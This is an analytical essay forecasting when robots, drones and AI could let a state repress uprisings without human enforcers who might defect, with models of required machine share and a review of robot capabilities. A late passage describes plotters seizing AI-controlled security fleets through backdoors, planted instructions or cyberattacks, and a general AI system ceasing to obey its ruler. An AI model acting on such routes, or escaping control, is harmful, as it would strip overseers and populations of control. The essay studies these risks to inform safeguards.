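# When could a state run internal security without human enforcers?

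## Why the date matters and what has to be true first

Internal security is a state's use of force and detention to keep control of its own population. Every state so far has relied on people to do this work. These enforcers, who include police officers, riot troopers, soldiers and prison guards, use or directly threaten physical force for the state inside its borders. Because they are people, they can refuse orders, stay away or change sides during an uprising. Political scientists call this defection, and it has helped bring down governments that still had plenty of weapons.

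Robots, armed drones and automated surveillance could take over part of the enforcers' work. If they took over enough of it, a government could survive an uprising even when its enforcers refused to act. The date matters to anyone who wants to prevent that, because limits on such machines and rules about who commands them have to exist before the machines are in service. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes the same point about the safeguards it proposes. The date also matters to rulers, because a government that would fall to a mutiny today only has to stay in power until machines can do enough of the enforcers' work.

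### Why uprisings depend on enforcers

In the Harvard Gazette interview *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019), Erica Chenoweth, a Harvard political scientist who studies civil resistance, lists four things that a successful nonviolent campaign needs. The first is large, diverse and sustained participation, and the second is loyalty shifts among security forces and other elites. Chenoweth told the Belfer Center that large crowds matter because they can provoke those shifts. A standard example is Serbia in 2000, where security forces changed their loyalty after Slobodan Milošević claimed to have won an election. If security were automated, people could still gather in large numbers, but they would be less likely to bring down the government because there would be fewer human enforcers to change sides.

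Statistical studies tentatively support this. Nepstad (2016), in *Civil Resistance and Military Dynamics*, cites a finding by Chenoweth and Maria Stephan that civil resistance is 46 times more likely to bring regime change if the military defects. That figure probably overstates the causal effect, because soldiers desert more readily from a government they already expect to lose. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, call the evidence that nonviolent campaigns cause more defection "limited and mixed", partly because studies combine different kinds of disloyalty. In their own data, nonviolent campaigns make enforcers more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw support from it, while desertion and side-switching are more common in violent campaigns. So a government facing a peaceful uprising mostly has to replace enforcers who fail to act, which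 is easier for machines than fighting an army that has changed sides.

In August 2024 Bangladesh's army largely stood by while protesters forced out the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. The protests began with students opposing a quota for public service jobs and grew into a movement to remove her. Police and paramilitary units fired rifles and shotguns into crowds. OHCHR's *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025), the report of a United Nations inquiry, estimates that as many as 1,400 people may have died. The shooting did not end the protests, and Hasina imposed a curfew and sent out 27,000 soldiers. On 3 August junior officers told the army chief that they did not want to shoot protesters, and the next evening he and his generals decided that troops would not open fire to enforce the curfew, according to Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal (2024), in *Bangladesh army refused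 to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate*. On 5 August hundreds of thousands of people marched on central Dhaka. The police kept shooting, but the army and the border guards largely stood by. At about 2 p.m. a military helicopter flew Hasina out of the city.

The accounts differ on when Hasina learned of the decision. Reuters' sources describe a message from the army chief after the generals' meeting. OHCHR found that the army chief and other security officials assured her late that evening that they could hold Dhaka, and that he told her otherwise only the next morning. Either way, no army unit had to fight on the protesters' side. The government fell because the army, the reserve it was counting on, stayed passive. Machines that could replace that reserve might have changed the outcome, even if every police officer had still been human.

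Rulers also have older ways to limit defection, such as splitting the security forces into specialised bodies. In research summarised by the Peace Science Digest, the likelihood of defection in a given year of a campaign falls from 76% to 14% when an average country moves from minimal to moderate specialisation. Machines would add to such arrangements, so a state that has already divided its forces may need fewer machines.

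### What the machines would have to do

Enforcement consists of different jobs. The Bangladeshi government carried out nearly all of them within five weeks, and the examples below come from OHCHR's account.

- Watching: intelligence agencies shared surveillance data to guide mass arrests.
- Patrolling: soldiers went onto the streets under a national curfew.
- Dispersing crowds: police used tear gas, rubber bullets and stun grenades before they turned to rifles.
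- Arresting: police and a paramilitary battalion reported more than 11,700 arrests.
- Guarding: an auxiliary force, the Ansar, often protects government buildings.
- Detaining: the counter-terrorism police held people, children among them, at their headquarters.
- Using lethal force: forensic doctors who examined 130 deaths found that bullets from military rifles had caused about two thirds of them.
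- Holding territory: a joint operation reopened the highway from Dhaka to Chattogram, and the plan for 5 August was to keep marchers out of the city centre.

Bangladesh's government had ample means to kill and used them for weeks, but it still lost control of the streets. This suggests that public debate about "killer robots", which is almost entirely about lethal force, is too narrow. A forecast that covers only armed drones leaves out most of the work of internal security.

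### Where the question came from

The campaign against autonomous weapons (those that select and attack targets without human intervention) raised the worry early. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) is mainly about civilians in wartime, but it also warns that a dictator who used emotionless robots against the population would not have to fear soldiers changing sides.

In a 2013 TED talk, *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot*, the novelist Daniel Suarez placed the idea in a longer history. In 1400, he said, the best weapons were expensive, and the few who could afford them dominated everyone else. Gunpowder made the size of an army matter more, so rulers had to rely on more of their people and began to share power with them. Autonomous weapons need very few people, so they could reverse what Suarez called "a five-century trend toward democracy". *Near-Term Risk*, a post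 on the forum LessWrong that summer, added that a tyrant has to convince soldiers, who can revolt, but not drones. One reader replied that human soldiers also torture and rape without orders, abuses that obedient drones would not commit on their own, and that a drone's decisions can leave a permanent record.

The economist Noah Smith turned the same history into an argument about cost in a March 2014 essay, *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*, which also ran in Quartz as *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*. Smith argued that because guns are cheap and easy to learn, power has for centuries depended on motivating large numbers of ordinary people. Even Stalin and Mao had to win popular support. In his account, that dependence ends when robot armies become more cost-effective than human infantry, and a tyranny that robots enforce would then survive any shift in public opinion.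 The history is shakier than either Suarez or Smith allows. Infantry with guns dominated European battlefields long before most Europeans could vote, and many kings grew stronger in between. But the claim about the future requires only that rulers today depend on enforcers, whether or not gunpowder caused democracy.

Heather Roff, a scholar of autonomous weapons, described the political mechanism in a 2014 post on the blog Duck of Minerva. Roff drew on a theory by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that leaders survive by rewarding a "winning coalition", the group whose support keeps them in office. Enforcers expect pay, status or favours. A ruler who could automate repression would owe them nothing, and could frighten the other members of the coalition into obeying instead of rewarding them. Roff considered the objection that government needs large institutions full of people who all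 want something, and replied that every such system in history has relied on humans to do the terrorising, so the past is a poor guide to a system that does not. This answers the claim that automated repression is impossible, but gives no reason to expect it soon.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve human interests largely because they need human participation, and it describes two ways human security forces restrain a government. The government cannot do too much harm to its enforcers or the population they come from, because the enforcers could overthrow it or let others do so. Enforcers can also refuse particular orders, as whole organisations or individually. Automation weakens both restraints, and AI surveillance might also let a state shut down unrest before it builds. Forethought (2025) observes that "even dictators rely on others" and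 argues that advanced AI would make it feasible to replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to one person. It adds that AI systems will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law. Machines could in principle refuse unlawful orders too, if their makers built them to do so and nobody with access changed that.

These works differ in what they date, and several give no date at all.

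| Work | What it dates | When |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch (2012) | Fully autonomous weapons, citing military and robotics experts | 20 to 30 years, so 2032 to 2042 |
| Suarez (2013) | Nothing specific | "Time is a factor" |
| Smith (2014) | Drones able to fight people unaided | "Next couple of decades", so about 2034 |
| Roff (2014) | Every country owning some uncrewed aircraft | Within 20 years, so by 2034 |
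| Kulveit and colleagues (2025) | No date for automated security forces | None |
| Forethought (2025) | AI that surpasses human experts | Plausibly 5 or 10 years, so 2030 to 2035 |

None of these dates is an estimate of when a state could do without its human enforcers. Human Rights Watch and Smith give dates for the ability to kill, and Forethought gives one for a level of AI ability. Much else would have to follow before a police force could run on that AI.

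### A chain of conditions

With so little to borrow, a forecast has to work from the parts. Five conditions must hold at the same time:

1. Machines can do the tasks, on real streets and against people who resist.
2. Factories can build enough of them.
3. The state can afford to buy them and keep them running.
4. The state chooses to buy them and to use them on its own population.
5. Few humans can still block their use.

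The last condition is easy to overlook because a state that removes soldiers from the street still needs people to authorise shots, repair machines and maintain the network. In a comment under Roff's post, a reader considers riot-control robots that need a good deal of remote supervision. The operators could be fewer than the troops they replace, and digital records would expose any who held back. They could also work in a handful of buildings, where a few armed loyalists could watch over many unarmed staff. The state would still employ humans at every step, but it could contain their refusal much more easily. Human Rights Watch similarly counts a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervision is too limited to matter.

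If T1 to T5 are the years in which the five conditions are first met, a state could first run internal security without human enforcers in the latest of those years, T = max(T1, ..., T5). Faster progress on any condition except the slowest would not bring that date forward. For example, if robots could police a city in 2030 but no state could afford a fleet of them until 2045, the date would be 2045 or later.

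The formula also shows why confident forecasts about single conditions do not add up to a confident forecast about the whole. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five conditions has an even chance of holding by 2040. The chance that all five hold by then is about 3% (0.5⁵) if they are independent, and 50% if they always arrive together.

These conditions are partly linked, because AI progress affects several of them at once. Better AI makes robots more capable, and it could also help design them, run the factories that build them and replace their remote operators. Forethought notes that once AI can automate research on AI software and hardware, many capabilities might appear at around the same time. It also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 after production scales up. The decision to buy robots depends less on technology.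 Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to push governments towards automation, but a legislature can still refuse to fund it, and a ruler may trust a loyal regiment more than a supplier's software.

Strength in one condition can also make up for weakness in another. An oil-rich monarchy with a small population can pay prices that a large, poor state could not afford, and a government with many mediocre machines may do as well as one with a few good ones. The date will therefore differ from country to country.

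### Possible, affordable, deployed

Forecasts in this field often conflate three dates. A task becomes technically possible when some machine can do it reliably in realistic conditions. It becomes affordable at scale when a state could buy and run a large enough fleet within a budget it would accept. The machines are deployed when enough of them are in service to affect the course of an uprising, which requires far more than a first unit on parade.

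The gaps between these dates can be wide. Suarez showed his audience two automatic sniper stations on the border between North and South Korea. Both could identify a human target and fire, one of them at more than a kilometre, but a person still decided whether to shoot. Suarez stressed that this was a choice, not a technical requirement. Autonomous killing was therefore possible for this one task by 2013, but the operators chose not to use it. The task would be far harder on a city street full of bystanders than in a border strip where hardly anyone is supposed to be.

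Smith's threshold of robots cheaper than infantry belongs to the second date, and Smith has since written about how long the third can take. In *The future of war is the future of society* (Asia Times, 2025), Smith claims that the war in Ukraine has vindicated the drone forecast, but also points out that most of the Mongols' bow and stirrup technology was about a thousand years old when they conquered much of Asia. Cannon and muskets came a century before the great wars of the 1600s. Smith argues that the delay arose because states first had to learn to tax, borrow and organise on the scale that the new weapons allowed. Ideas and goods moved slowly in those centuries, so these lags are weak evidence about how many years a modern state would need. They are better evidence that a machine can work long before a government is able to rely on it.

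## How much automation would change the outcome of an uprising

To survive a mutiny, a government needs only enough machines to make up for the police officers and soldiers who refuse to act. That number depends on how much force it takes to hold power and on how many enforcers defect, and both vary widely between uprisings.

### Levels of automation

The levels are easiest to define by what human defection can still achieve.

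- Partial automation: machines do some enforcement tasks, but human defection can still decide an uprising.
- Majority automation: machines supply most of the force available on the street, so only very wide defection can decide an uprising.
- Near-total automation: the remaining humans are too few, or too easy to replace, for their defection to decide an uprising.

These levels are based on the machine share, the fraction of a state's usable coercive capacity that machines supply without needing a person's consent at the moment of use. Counting robots does not measure this share, because some robots work only if an operator is willing to steer them into a crowd. Their capacity counts toward the human share, since the operator can refuse.

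Suppose a state gets 60% of its capacity from officers on the street and 40% from robots, and 80% of the officers defect. If the robots work without operators, the state keeps all of the robots and a fifth of the officers, or 52% of its capacity. If every robot in the same fleet needs a willing operator, and operators defect at the same rate as officers, the state keeps only 20%.

Remote operation can still help a ruler by making defection less likely. One reader commenting on Roff's Duck of Minerva post suggested that a few armed loyalists could guard many operators, and also expected operators to be less willing to sacrifice themselves in combat. In the example above, the state would keep half its capacity if no more than 5% of the operators refused. If robots supplied half of the capacity instead of 40%, up to 20% of the operators could refuse. The same reader noted that police out of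 physical danger can wait longer before using force and rely more on nonlethal weapons, which would give a protest movement fewer powerful symbols.

### A simple model

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, connects these levels to numbers. Treat a state's full coercive capacity as 1. Let m be the machine share, d the share of humans who defect and r the share of full capacity that the regime needs to hold power. Humans supply 1 − m of the total, and defection removes d(1 − m). The regime holds if what remains is at least r:

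1 − d(1 − m) ≥ r

Solving for m gives the machine share that the regime needs:

m ≥ 1 − (1 − r)/d

If a regime needs half of its full capacity to survive (r = 0.5) and 80% of its enforcers defect (d = 0.8), machines must supply at least 37.5% of its full capacity. Without machines, it would keep 20% of its capacity and fall.

This version assumes that defectors stay at home. If they fight the regime instead, each one removes a unit of force from the government and adds one to its opponents, so the loss counts twice. The condition becomes 1 − 2d(1 − m) ≥ r, and the machine share needed rises to about 69%. Dahl and colleagues found that shirking is more common in nonviolent campaigns, so a state facing peaceful protesters might need little more than half as many machines as one facing an armed revolt.

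The table below gives the machine share needed for other values. The first figure in each cell applies if defectors stay passive, and the second applies if they fight.

| Capacity needed to hold power | 50% defect | 80% defect | All defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% / 30% | 13% / 56% | 30% / 65% |
| 50% | 0% / 50% | 38% / 69% | 50% / 75% |
| 70% | 40% / 70% | 63% / 81% | 70% / 85% |

Near-total automation begins at the figures in the last column, where the regime survives even if every human defects. When defectors stay passive, that point is m = r. A regime that needs only half of its capacity would therefore reach near-total automation once machines supplied half of its force, so majority automation would hardly exist as a separate stage. It would be a distinct stage for a regime that needs 70%. With machines supplying 55% of that regime's force, two thirds of its human enforcers would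 have to defect to bring it down, compared with 30% if it had no machines.

### Estimates from real uprisings

Past uprisings give rough bounds on r and d. Without machines, a regime holds if 1 − d is at least r, so a regime that fell probably needed more than 1 − d of its capacity.

Sheikh Hasina's government fell in Bangladesh in 2024 while the army and border guards largely stood by. If those forces made up 60% of the capacity available in Dhaka (a guess for illustration), the fall suggests that the government needed more than the remaining 40%. If it needed 50%, machines supplying 17% of the total could have kept Hasina in power, provided that they could do the army's job.

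Egypt in 2013 was what openDemocracy's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* calls full defection, when an entire institution openly stops cooperating with the ruler and tries to replace him. Some senior army officers had been asking liberal opposition groups since February whether they would approve of the military removing President Mohamed Morsi. For the army, d was close to 1, and the loss counted twice because the army acted against Morsi. If r was 0.5, machines would have had to supply 75% of the force. They would also have had to answer to Morsi, since robots under the generals' command would have strengthened the coup.

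Iran in January 2026 shows that human forces can still kill on a large scale to stop an uprising. Protests began in late December. FDD's Long War Journal (2026), published by a Washington think tank, describes unprecedented crowds in cities across the country after Reza Pahlavi, the son of the last shah, called for demonstrations from 8 January. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The 48 Hours When Iran's Future Hung in the Balance* (2026), the uprising came close to succeeding, and only a crackdown far deadlier than the one at Tiananmen Square stopped it.

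Defection seems to have stayed low. RUSI's *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?*, from a British defence think tank, found few credible signs of high-level defections and limited evidence that the authorities had to rely heavily on elite units of the Revolutionary Guards. The Insider, an investigative news outlet, estimated that about 50,000 police, Guards and members of the Basij militia took part directly in the repression. The Guards and the Basij together number close to a million, which would put r at 5% or less. That figure is almost certainly too low, because many Basij members are part-time volunteers and units that never fired a shot can still deter a crowd. If only 150,000 people were trained, armed and willing to do this work, r would be about a third.

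So few people were enough partly because they killed so many. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016) note in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* that brutal repression can end a nonviolent campaign quickly. A ruler can therefore lower r by ordering more violence, but with human forces the order may also raise d, as it did when Bangladeshi officers refused to fire. Machines would weaken this trade-off because they would not depend on anyone's willingness to shoot.

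Statistical studies do not measure d. The figures in the Peace Science Digest, for example, do not show what share of enforcers takes part. The research also suggests that defection depends on how a ruler divides the forces. Specialising them by task is associated with less defection, but *Military Defection* (Dahl, 2016) found more defection in regimes that rely on a broad set of "coup-proofing" measures, which protect a ruler from the security forces. In a study of anti-authoritarian civil resistance campaigns from 1950 to 2011, Neu (2021) found that a dictator's personal control of the military makes disloyalty more likely. One reason is that it divides loyalists from everyone else. A robot force that only the ruler controls looks more like coup-proofing than specialisation, so it might increase defection among the remaining humans.

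### What the model leaves out

The largest simplification is that d is a fixed number. Soldiers decide partly by guessing what other soldiers will do. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, explained this in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that a military coup succeeds when the plotters convince the rest of the military that it has already succeeded, because nobody wants a bloodbath and everyone wants to be on the winning side. This is why plotters seize radio stations. Davidson said that a tenth of the forces can therefore be enough if the rest stay inactive.

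The same process could help a ruler facing a crowd. If machines visibly hold the main squares, some wavering soldiers will conclude that the government will survive. Suppose d falls as the machine share rises, so d = 0.8(1 − m). With r = 0.5, the machine share needed then drops from 37.5% to about 21%. If soldiers resented the machines so much that they all defected, the share needed would rise to 50%.

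The model also leaves out time. Robots that need nobody's consent to act may soon need technicians, so a government with a fragile fleet would have to defeat an uprising quickly. If a fleet supplied half of a state's capacity and lost 5% of its remaining machines each day during a technicians' strike, it would supply about 30% of the state's original capacity after ten days and 8% after five weeks, roughly the length of the Bangladeshi uprising.

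Machines that can patrol but cannot make arrests do not replace officers who refuse to make arrests, however many machines there are. Weak security forces also do not cause an uprising by themselves. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran later in 2026, they struck facilities of the Guards, the Basij and the police. Supporters of the strikes expected them to weaken the security forces and set off a popular revolt, as the Journal of Democracy recounts, but the regime remained in place.

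### Cases where a national average misleads

A small loyal guard can reduce the number of machines a government needs to survive an uprising. Anonymous Iranian officials said that Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader during the January protests, was in closer contact with the Revolutionary Guards than with the army or police because he saw almost no risk that the Guards would defect, according to FDD's Long War Journal. In the model, a guard that holds 10% of capacity and never defects lowers the share that machines must supply from 37.5% to 27.5%. This is still partial automation, because the government would fall if the guard defected at the same rate as everyone else. A guard that controlled the machines could also take power for itself.

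Machines that only watch people and block roads supply little force, so they add little to the machine share. They can still reduce r by helping the state find organisers early or keep crowds apart. MIT's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* describes research on how the use of facial recognition against local unrest in China and the development of the technology reinforce each other. If such tools cut r from 0.5 to 0.4, the machine share needed would fall from 37.5% to 25%. But cameras cannot detain anyone, so once a large crowd has gathered, the outcome still depends on whether officers obey.

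A ruler might also automate the capital first. Suppose that a fifth of the state's capacity is in the capital, that machines supply 60% of the force there and none elsewhere, and that 80% of all enforcers defect. Machines make up only 12% of the national force, and the state keeps about 30% of its capacity nationally but 68% in the capital. The government would lose the provinces but hold the palace, the ministries and the broadcasting stations. If Singh is right about expectations, holding those buildings might be enough to stop further defections, and the government could then send machines to retake other cities. Its opponents would have to cut off the capital's food, fuel or electricity before then.

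### Formal models of repression and automation

Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) believe their paper, *Automation and Repression*, is the first to model automation and revolt together, though it considers automation in factories and offices, not in police forces. Workers in the model each receive an imprecise signal of the regime's strength and then decide whether to revolt. A revolt succeeds if enough of them join. Someone who stays out earns the wage w, and someone who joins a successful revolt gains a benefit b, minus the costs of taking part. The regime's chance of survival is w/b. Because b rises with the income of capital owners, that chance depends on labour's share of national income relative to capital's. Automation lowers labour's share and so makes a successful revolt more likely.

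A state that represents capital owners can respond with redistribution or repression. Redistribution costs more as automation spreads, while repression costs a fixed share of output. Once the economy has enough capital, the state therefore prefers repression unless the threat of revolt is weak or repression is very expensive. Repression then allows the state to automate further.

The same logic can lead capital owners to overthrow a democracy. In this case, repression costs a share R of output and fails with probability χ. If the capital stock is very large, the owners prefer a coup whenever the highest tax rate a democracy can impose is above 1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R). With R and χ both at 10%, that threshold is 19%.

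Acemoglu and colleagues justify the fixed cost by noting that repression needs security forces "trained and willing" to suppress protests. Enforcers who defect are no longer willing, so automating their work would change the model's inputs. If robots cut the chance of failure from 10% to 5% at the same cost, the tax threshold would fall from 19% to 14.5%, and owners would turn against democracies they would otherwise have tolerated. These results describe incentives in a stylised economy, and there is no evidence yet on how often real owners behave this way.

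*Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) models preventive repression, allowing for technology that helps protesters as well as governments. It finds that technological progress may strengthen authoritarian control overall. The model in *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2016) instead addresses why some rulers with well-funded and reliable security forces have suddenly stopped repressing, even when this led to their removal. A ruler with enough force to hold power may not use it, whether that force is made up of robots or loyal soldiers.

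### Objections

Many people doubt that any amount of force can make up for a ruler's lack of legitimacy. A government that has lost public support has to control its own country as an occupying army would. It still needs taxpayers, workers and informants, and a hostile population can sabotage mines, power lines and the robots. On this view, no practical number of machines can secure a territory unless the ruler is prepared to kill or expel its inhabitants.

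How much this matters depends on what the ruler needs from the population. A government funded by oil or minerals can concentrate its machines around a few sites. Davidson told AXRP about a military government in Ghana that handed power back because discontent was so widespread that it could not make society cooperate. He argued that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who withheld their cooperation. But running an economy would take a much more capable AI system than holding a public square. Before AI can run an economy, machines could save a government from an uprising but leave it with an insurgency. Gates and colleagues report that violent uprisings last about two and a half times as long as nonviolent ones on average. Some rulers would accept a long insurgency in the provinces if the alternative was quickly losing the capital.

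Another objection to focusing on full replacement is that partial automation matters more. In the model, the regime needs loyal humans equal to r − m of its full capacity. With r at 0.5, machines that supply 40% of capacity reduce the loyal force needed from half of full capacity to a tenth. A state with a capacity equal to 200,000 enforcers would have to keep 20,000 people loyal instead of 100,000, and could pay each of them five times as much from the same loyalty budget. The reader who replied to Roff also argued that less advanced robots could shrink the loyalist force a regime needs. An opinion writer in The Jerusalem Post asks how much the loyalty of Iran's security forces costs and what happens when the regime can no longer afford it. Partial automation would lower that cost, so its political effects could begin long before machines supplied most of the force.

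Enforcers may foresee losing their leverage, which is greatest while the machine share is small. Once m reaches r, passive defection can no longer bring down the government. Officers who expect to lose their jobs and influence therefore have a reason to block purchases or stage a coup early. This is difficult because, as Singh describes, each officer has to believe that others will act too. A gradual rollout also offers no obvious moment to act. A ruler can also start with machines that officers welcome, such as robots that take over dangerous work. The riskiest period for the ruler is probably when the fleet is large enough to alarm the army but too small to replace it.

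Machines could also make an autocracy less secure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that automated militaries could make coups more likely. Plotters might take over the AI that controls the machines through political subversion, backdoors, instructions planted by insiders, or cyberattacks. A regime with m = 0.6 and r = 0.5 could survive if every human enforcer stayed at home, but would fall immediately if someone else took control of the fleet. Human defection usually has to spread from unit to unit, whereas one stolen key might give plotters thousands of robots at once. A ruler can reduce this danger by buying from several suppliers and keeping the control systems separate, but must then trust more people.

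*Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch 2025) argues more broadly that autonomous AI is becoming a source of power that no state can hold to account, and that authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies. This applies poorly to a simple patrol robot that follows fixed instructions. The problem is more serious for a ruler who gives a general AI system command of the whole security force. That ruler would also have the fewest humans left to turn to if the system stopped obeying.

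## Which enforcement tasks robots can do

A robot adds to a state's machine share only if it can do work that the missing officers would have done. By late 2026, machines were good at watching people and killing them, but still poor at most of what police officers do in between, such as arresting and searching people, because those tasks require close physical contact with someone who may fight back.

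### Watching, patrolling and guarding

Surveillance is the easiest function to automate because most of it needs only sensors, records and software. According to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, an Israeli system called Lavender flagged about 37,000 potential targets in Gaza, and analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. Similar software could draw up arrest lists. People would still approve the names, but at that speed one analyst could review 1,440 in an eight-hour shift.

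Robots can also find their way around a city. *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain's (2026) assessment of robots for the research group Epoch AI, found that navigation was already in commercial use. Robots deliver food in several cities, carry goods around warehouses and inspect remote infrastructure.

The clearest police example is in Hangzhou, China, where the technology firm SUPCON Information has had 15 wheeled robots on traffic duty since May 2026. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how they detect offences such as riding without a helmet, warn the offender aloud and make traffic-police gestures in time with the lights. They move between preset positions without remote control. SUPCON says they have given more than 170,000 warnings, roughly 100 per robot per day, and helped cut helmetless riding and stop-line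 violations by more than 40%. Reuters could not verify these figures, and a drop in violations after the robots arrived would not show how much of it they caused.

China's traffic robots cannot stop anyone. According to Popa's *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (2026), a robot that detects an offence records it and sends the file to a police centre, where a person decides what to do. Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers, not to equipment. Changing the law would not enable these robots to work as riot police, since nothing suggests that arms made for traffic gestures could hold a struggling person. *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (People's Daily, 2026) describes a squad's deputy head directing one side of a junction while a robot directed the other. Such robots free officers for other duties, but those officers can still defect.

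In November, humanoid robots from another local company, DEEP Robotics, patrolled preset routes at the Hangzhou Marathon. Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*, quotes a company representative who called marathon security a good first job for robots because it combines dense crowds with repetitive tasks. Marathon crowds are also friendly, while protesters would have reason to push the robots over or paint their cameras. Strong sunlight and rain can already affect the traffic robots' sensors.

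Guarding a building is like patrolling with less movement. A robot that watches a gate and calls for help is feasible now, but it can keep people out only if it is strong enough to block them or carries a weapon, as the sniper stations on the Korean border do. Endurance is another limit. Popa says the Hangzhou robots work eight to nine hours a day, while Reuters gives their hours as 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., which allows for 11. Either way, guarding a post day and night would take about three robots.

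### Using lethal force and holding territory

The use of lethal force in war is close to fully automated. Vision of Humanity reports that Ukraine's Saker Scout drones can recognise 64 categories of military equipment and continue an attack on their own after losing GPS or radio contact. Russia's V2U drones identify targets without an operator. In one demonstration, a single person controlled more than 200 autonomous drones.

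Recognising military equipment is much easier than choosing targets in a protest, because a tank can be identified by its appearance while an organiser looks like anyone else in the crowd. Machines still lack the judgement to decide whom to attack. A ruler who is willing to kill bystanders needs much less of that judgement, so machines could become useful to a brutal regime years before they are useful to one that has to limit casualties.

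Drones are less suited to holding territory. They can kill people in a square, but they cannot check papers at a barrier or keep a ministry's doors shut. Those jobs need ground robots, which Ukrainian units have used in combat, mainly to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and lay mines. Wheeled and tracked vehicles do most of this work. Four-legged robots have played only a small part, mainly as scouts, because they carry little and their batteries last a few hours at most. Andreas Urbanski, a former Airbus defence employee whose analysis Vision of Humanity summarises, likewise expects most military robots to scout, clear mines and carry supplies rather than fight.

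In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade reported that it had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots carrying explosives. The surviving soldiers surrendered to the machines, and drones guided them to Ukrainian lines, where people took them into custody. Machines can therefore take prisoners by threat alone. But those soldiers were few, isolated and sure that the next robot would kill them. A crowd of thousands may refuse to move, and the ruler then has to carry out the threat or back down.

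### Dispersing crowds

Dropping a tear gas canister is technically much like dropping a grenade, so drones can already do that part of crowd control. But gas works only if people leave and stay away. Police usually follow it with a line of officers who push and grab whoever remains, and these officers are much harder to replace. A robot doing their job would have to keep its balance while several people shoved it, get up after a fall, and avoid crushing anyone underneath.

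Strength is probably not the main obstacle. Zhang reports that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree says its H2-X humanoid can lift the front of a car and shield a person from an attack. Even if these claims are accurate, a robot that strong also has to control its force very precisely to move a person without killing them.

### Arresting, searching and detaining

To make an arrest, an officer has to catch someone, hold them, bring their wrists together, fit handcuffs, search their clothes and walk them to a vehicle. Most of these steps need manual dexterity, which is among the weakest abilities of current robots.

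Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested AI models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten household and light industrial tasks, followed by ten scored attempts in new rooms. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 scored attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, but only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry reached the washing machine. Gripping the jacket of someone resisting arrest is much harder than handling a shirt lying on a chair.

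Tests on physical robots show the same weakness, but they also show it shrinking quickly. The robotics company XDOF had AI models control a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 trials of each. Average success rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier trials. Robot models in general still succeed much less often when a task involves complex contact, tools or flexible materials.

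Precision is another problem. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl 19 times out of 20 but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice in 20 attempts. Handcuffing a moving wrist is more like fitting the puzzle piece. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports, from the company's own charts, that Google DeepMind's July model, Gemini Robotics 2, picked objects up from a table 68.4% of the time but from the floor only 45.7%. Vision of Humanity cites a finding from Stanford University's AI Index that AI-powered robots fail nine in ten everyday tasks. The Index came out before the autumn models, so it probably understates what robots can do now.

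The chance of failure also grows with the number of steps in a task. Suppose an arrest takes six steps and a robot does each one correctly 96% of the time. If errors are independent and there are no second tries, the robot completes 78% of arrests. At 41% per step, it completes fewer than one in 100. To complete 95% of arrests, it must do each step correctly more than 99% of the time. Second tries would help, but the robot may not get one if the person breaks free and runs away.

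A state's robots do not have to arrest people the way human officers do. A machine could stun people or fire nets at them, which requires accurate aim more than dexterity. Someone would still have to search them and carry them away, so an arrest would need fewer officers but still some.

Detention is easier to automate than arrest because the state can design the building around the machines. Rivière and Denain found that warehouse robots pick items with more than 99% reliability, largely because the environment is stable and the task simple. Electronic doors, cameras and delivery carts could similarly let a few guards hold many prisoners. The comparison is limited because Amazon's Vulcan, one of the robots they describe, works in an area without people. Prison staff would still have to go in when prisoners fall ill, fight or barricade doors.

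### Why factory success does not carry over

The most impressive factory result of 2026 comes from Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid called Apollo 2, controlled by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the order the production line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, after several weeks of extra training. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) notes that the companies did not disclose how many trials they ran or how long the task took. The same model was much less reliable on some other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) describes company tests in which it closed a toolbox 93% of the time but swept rubbish into a dustpan only 52% of the time. An earlier model had scored zero on both.

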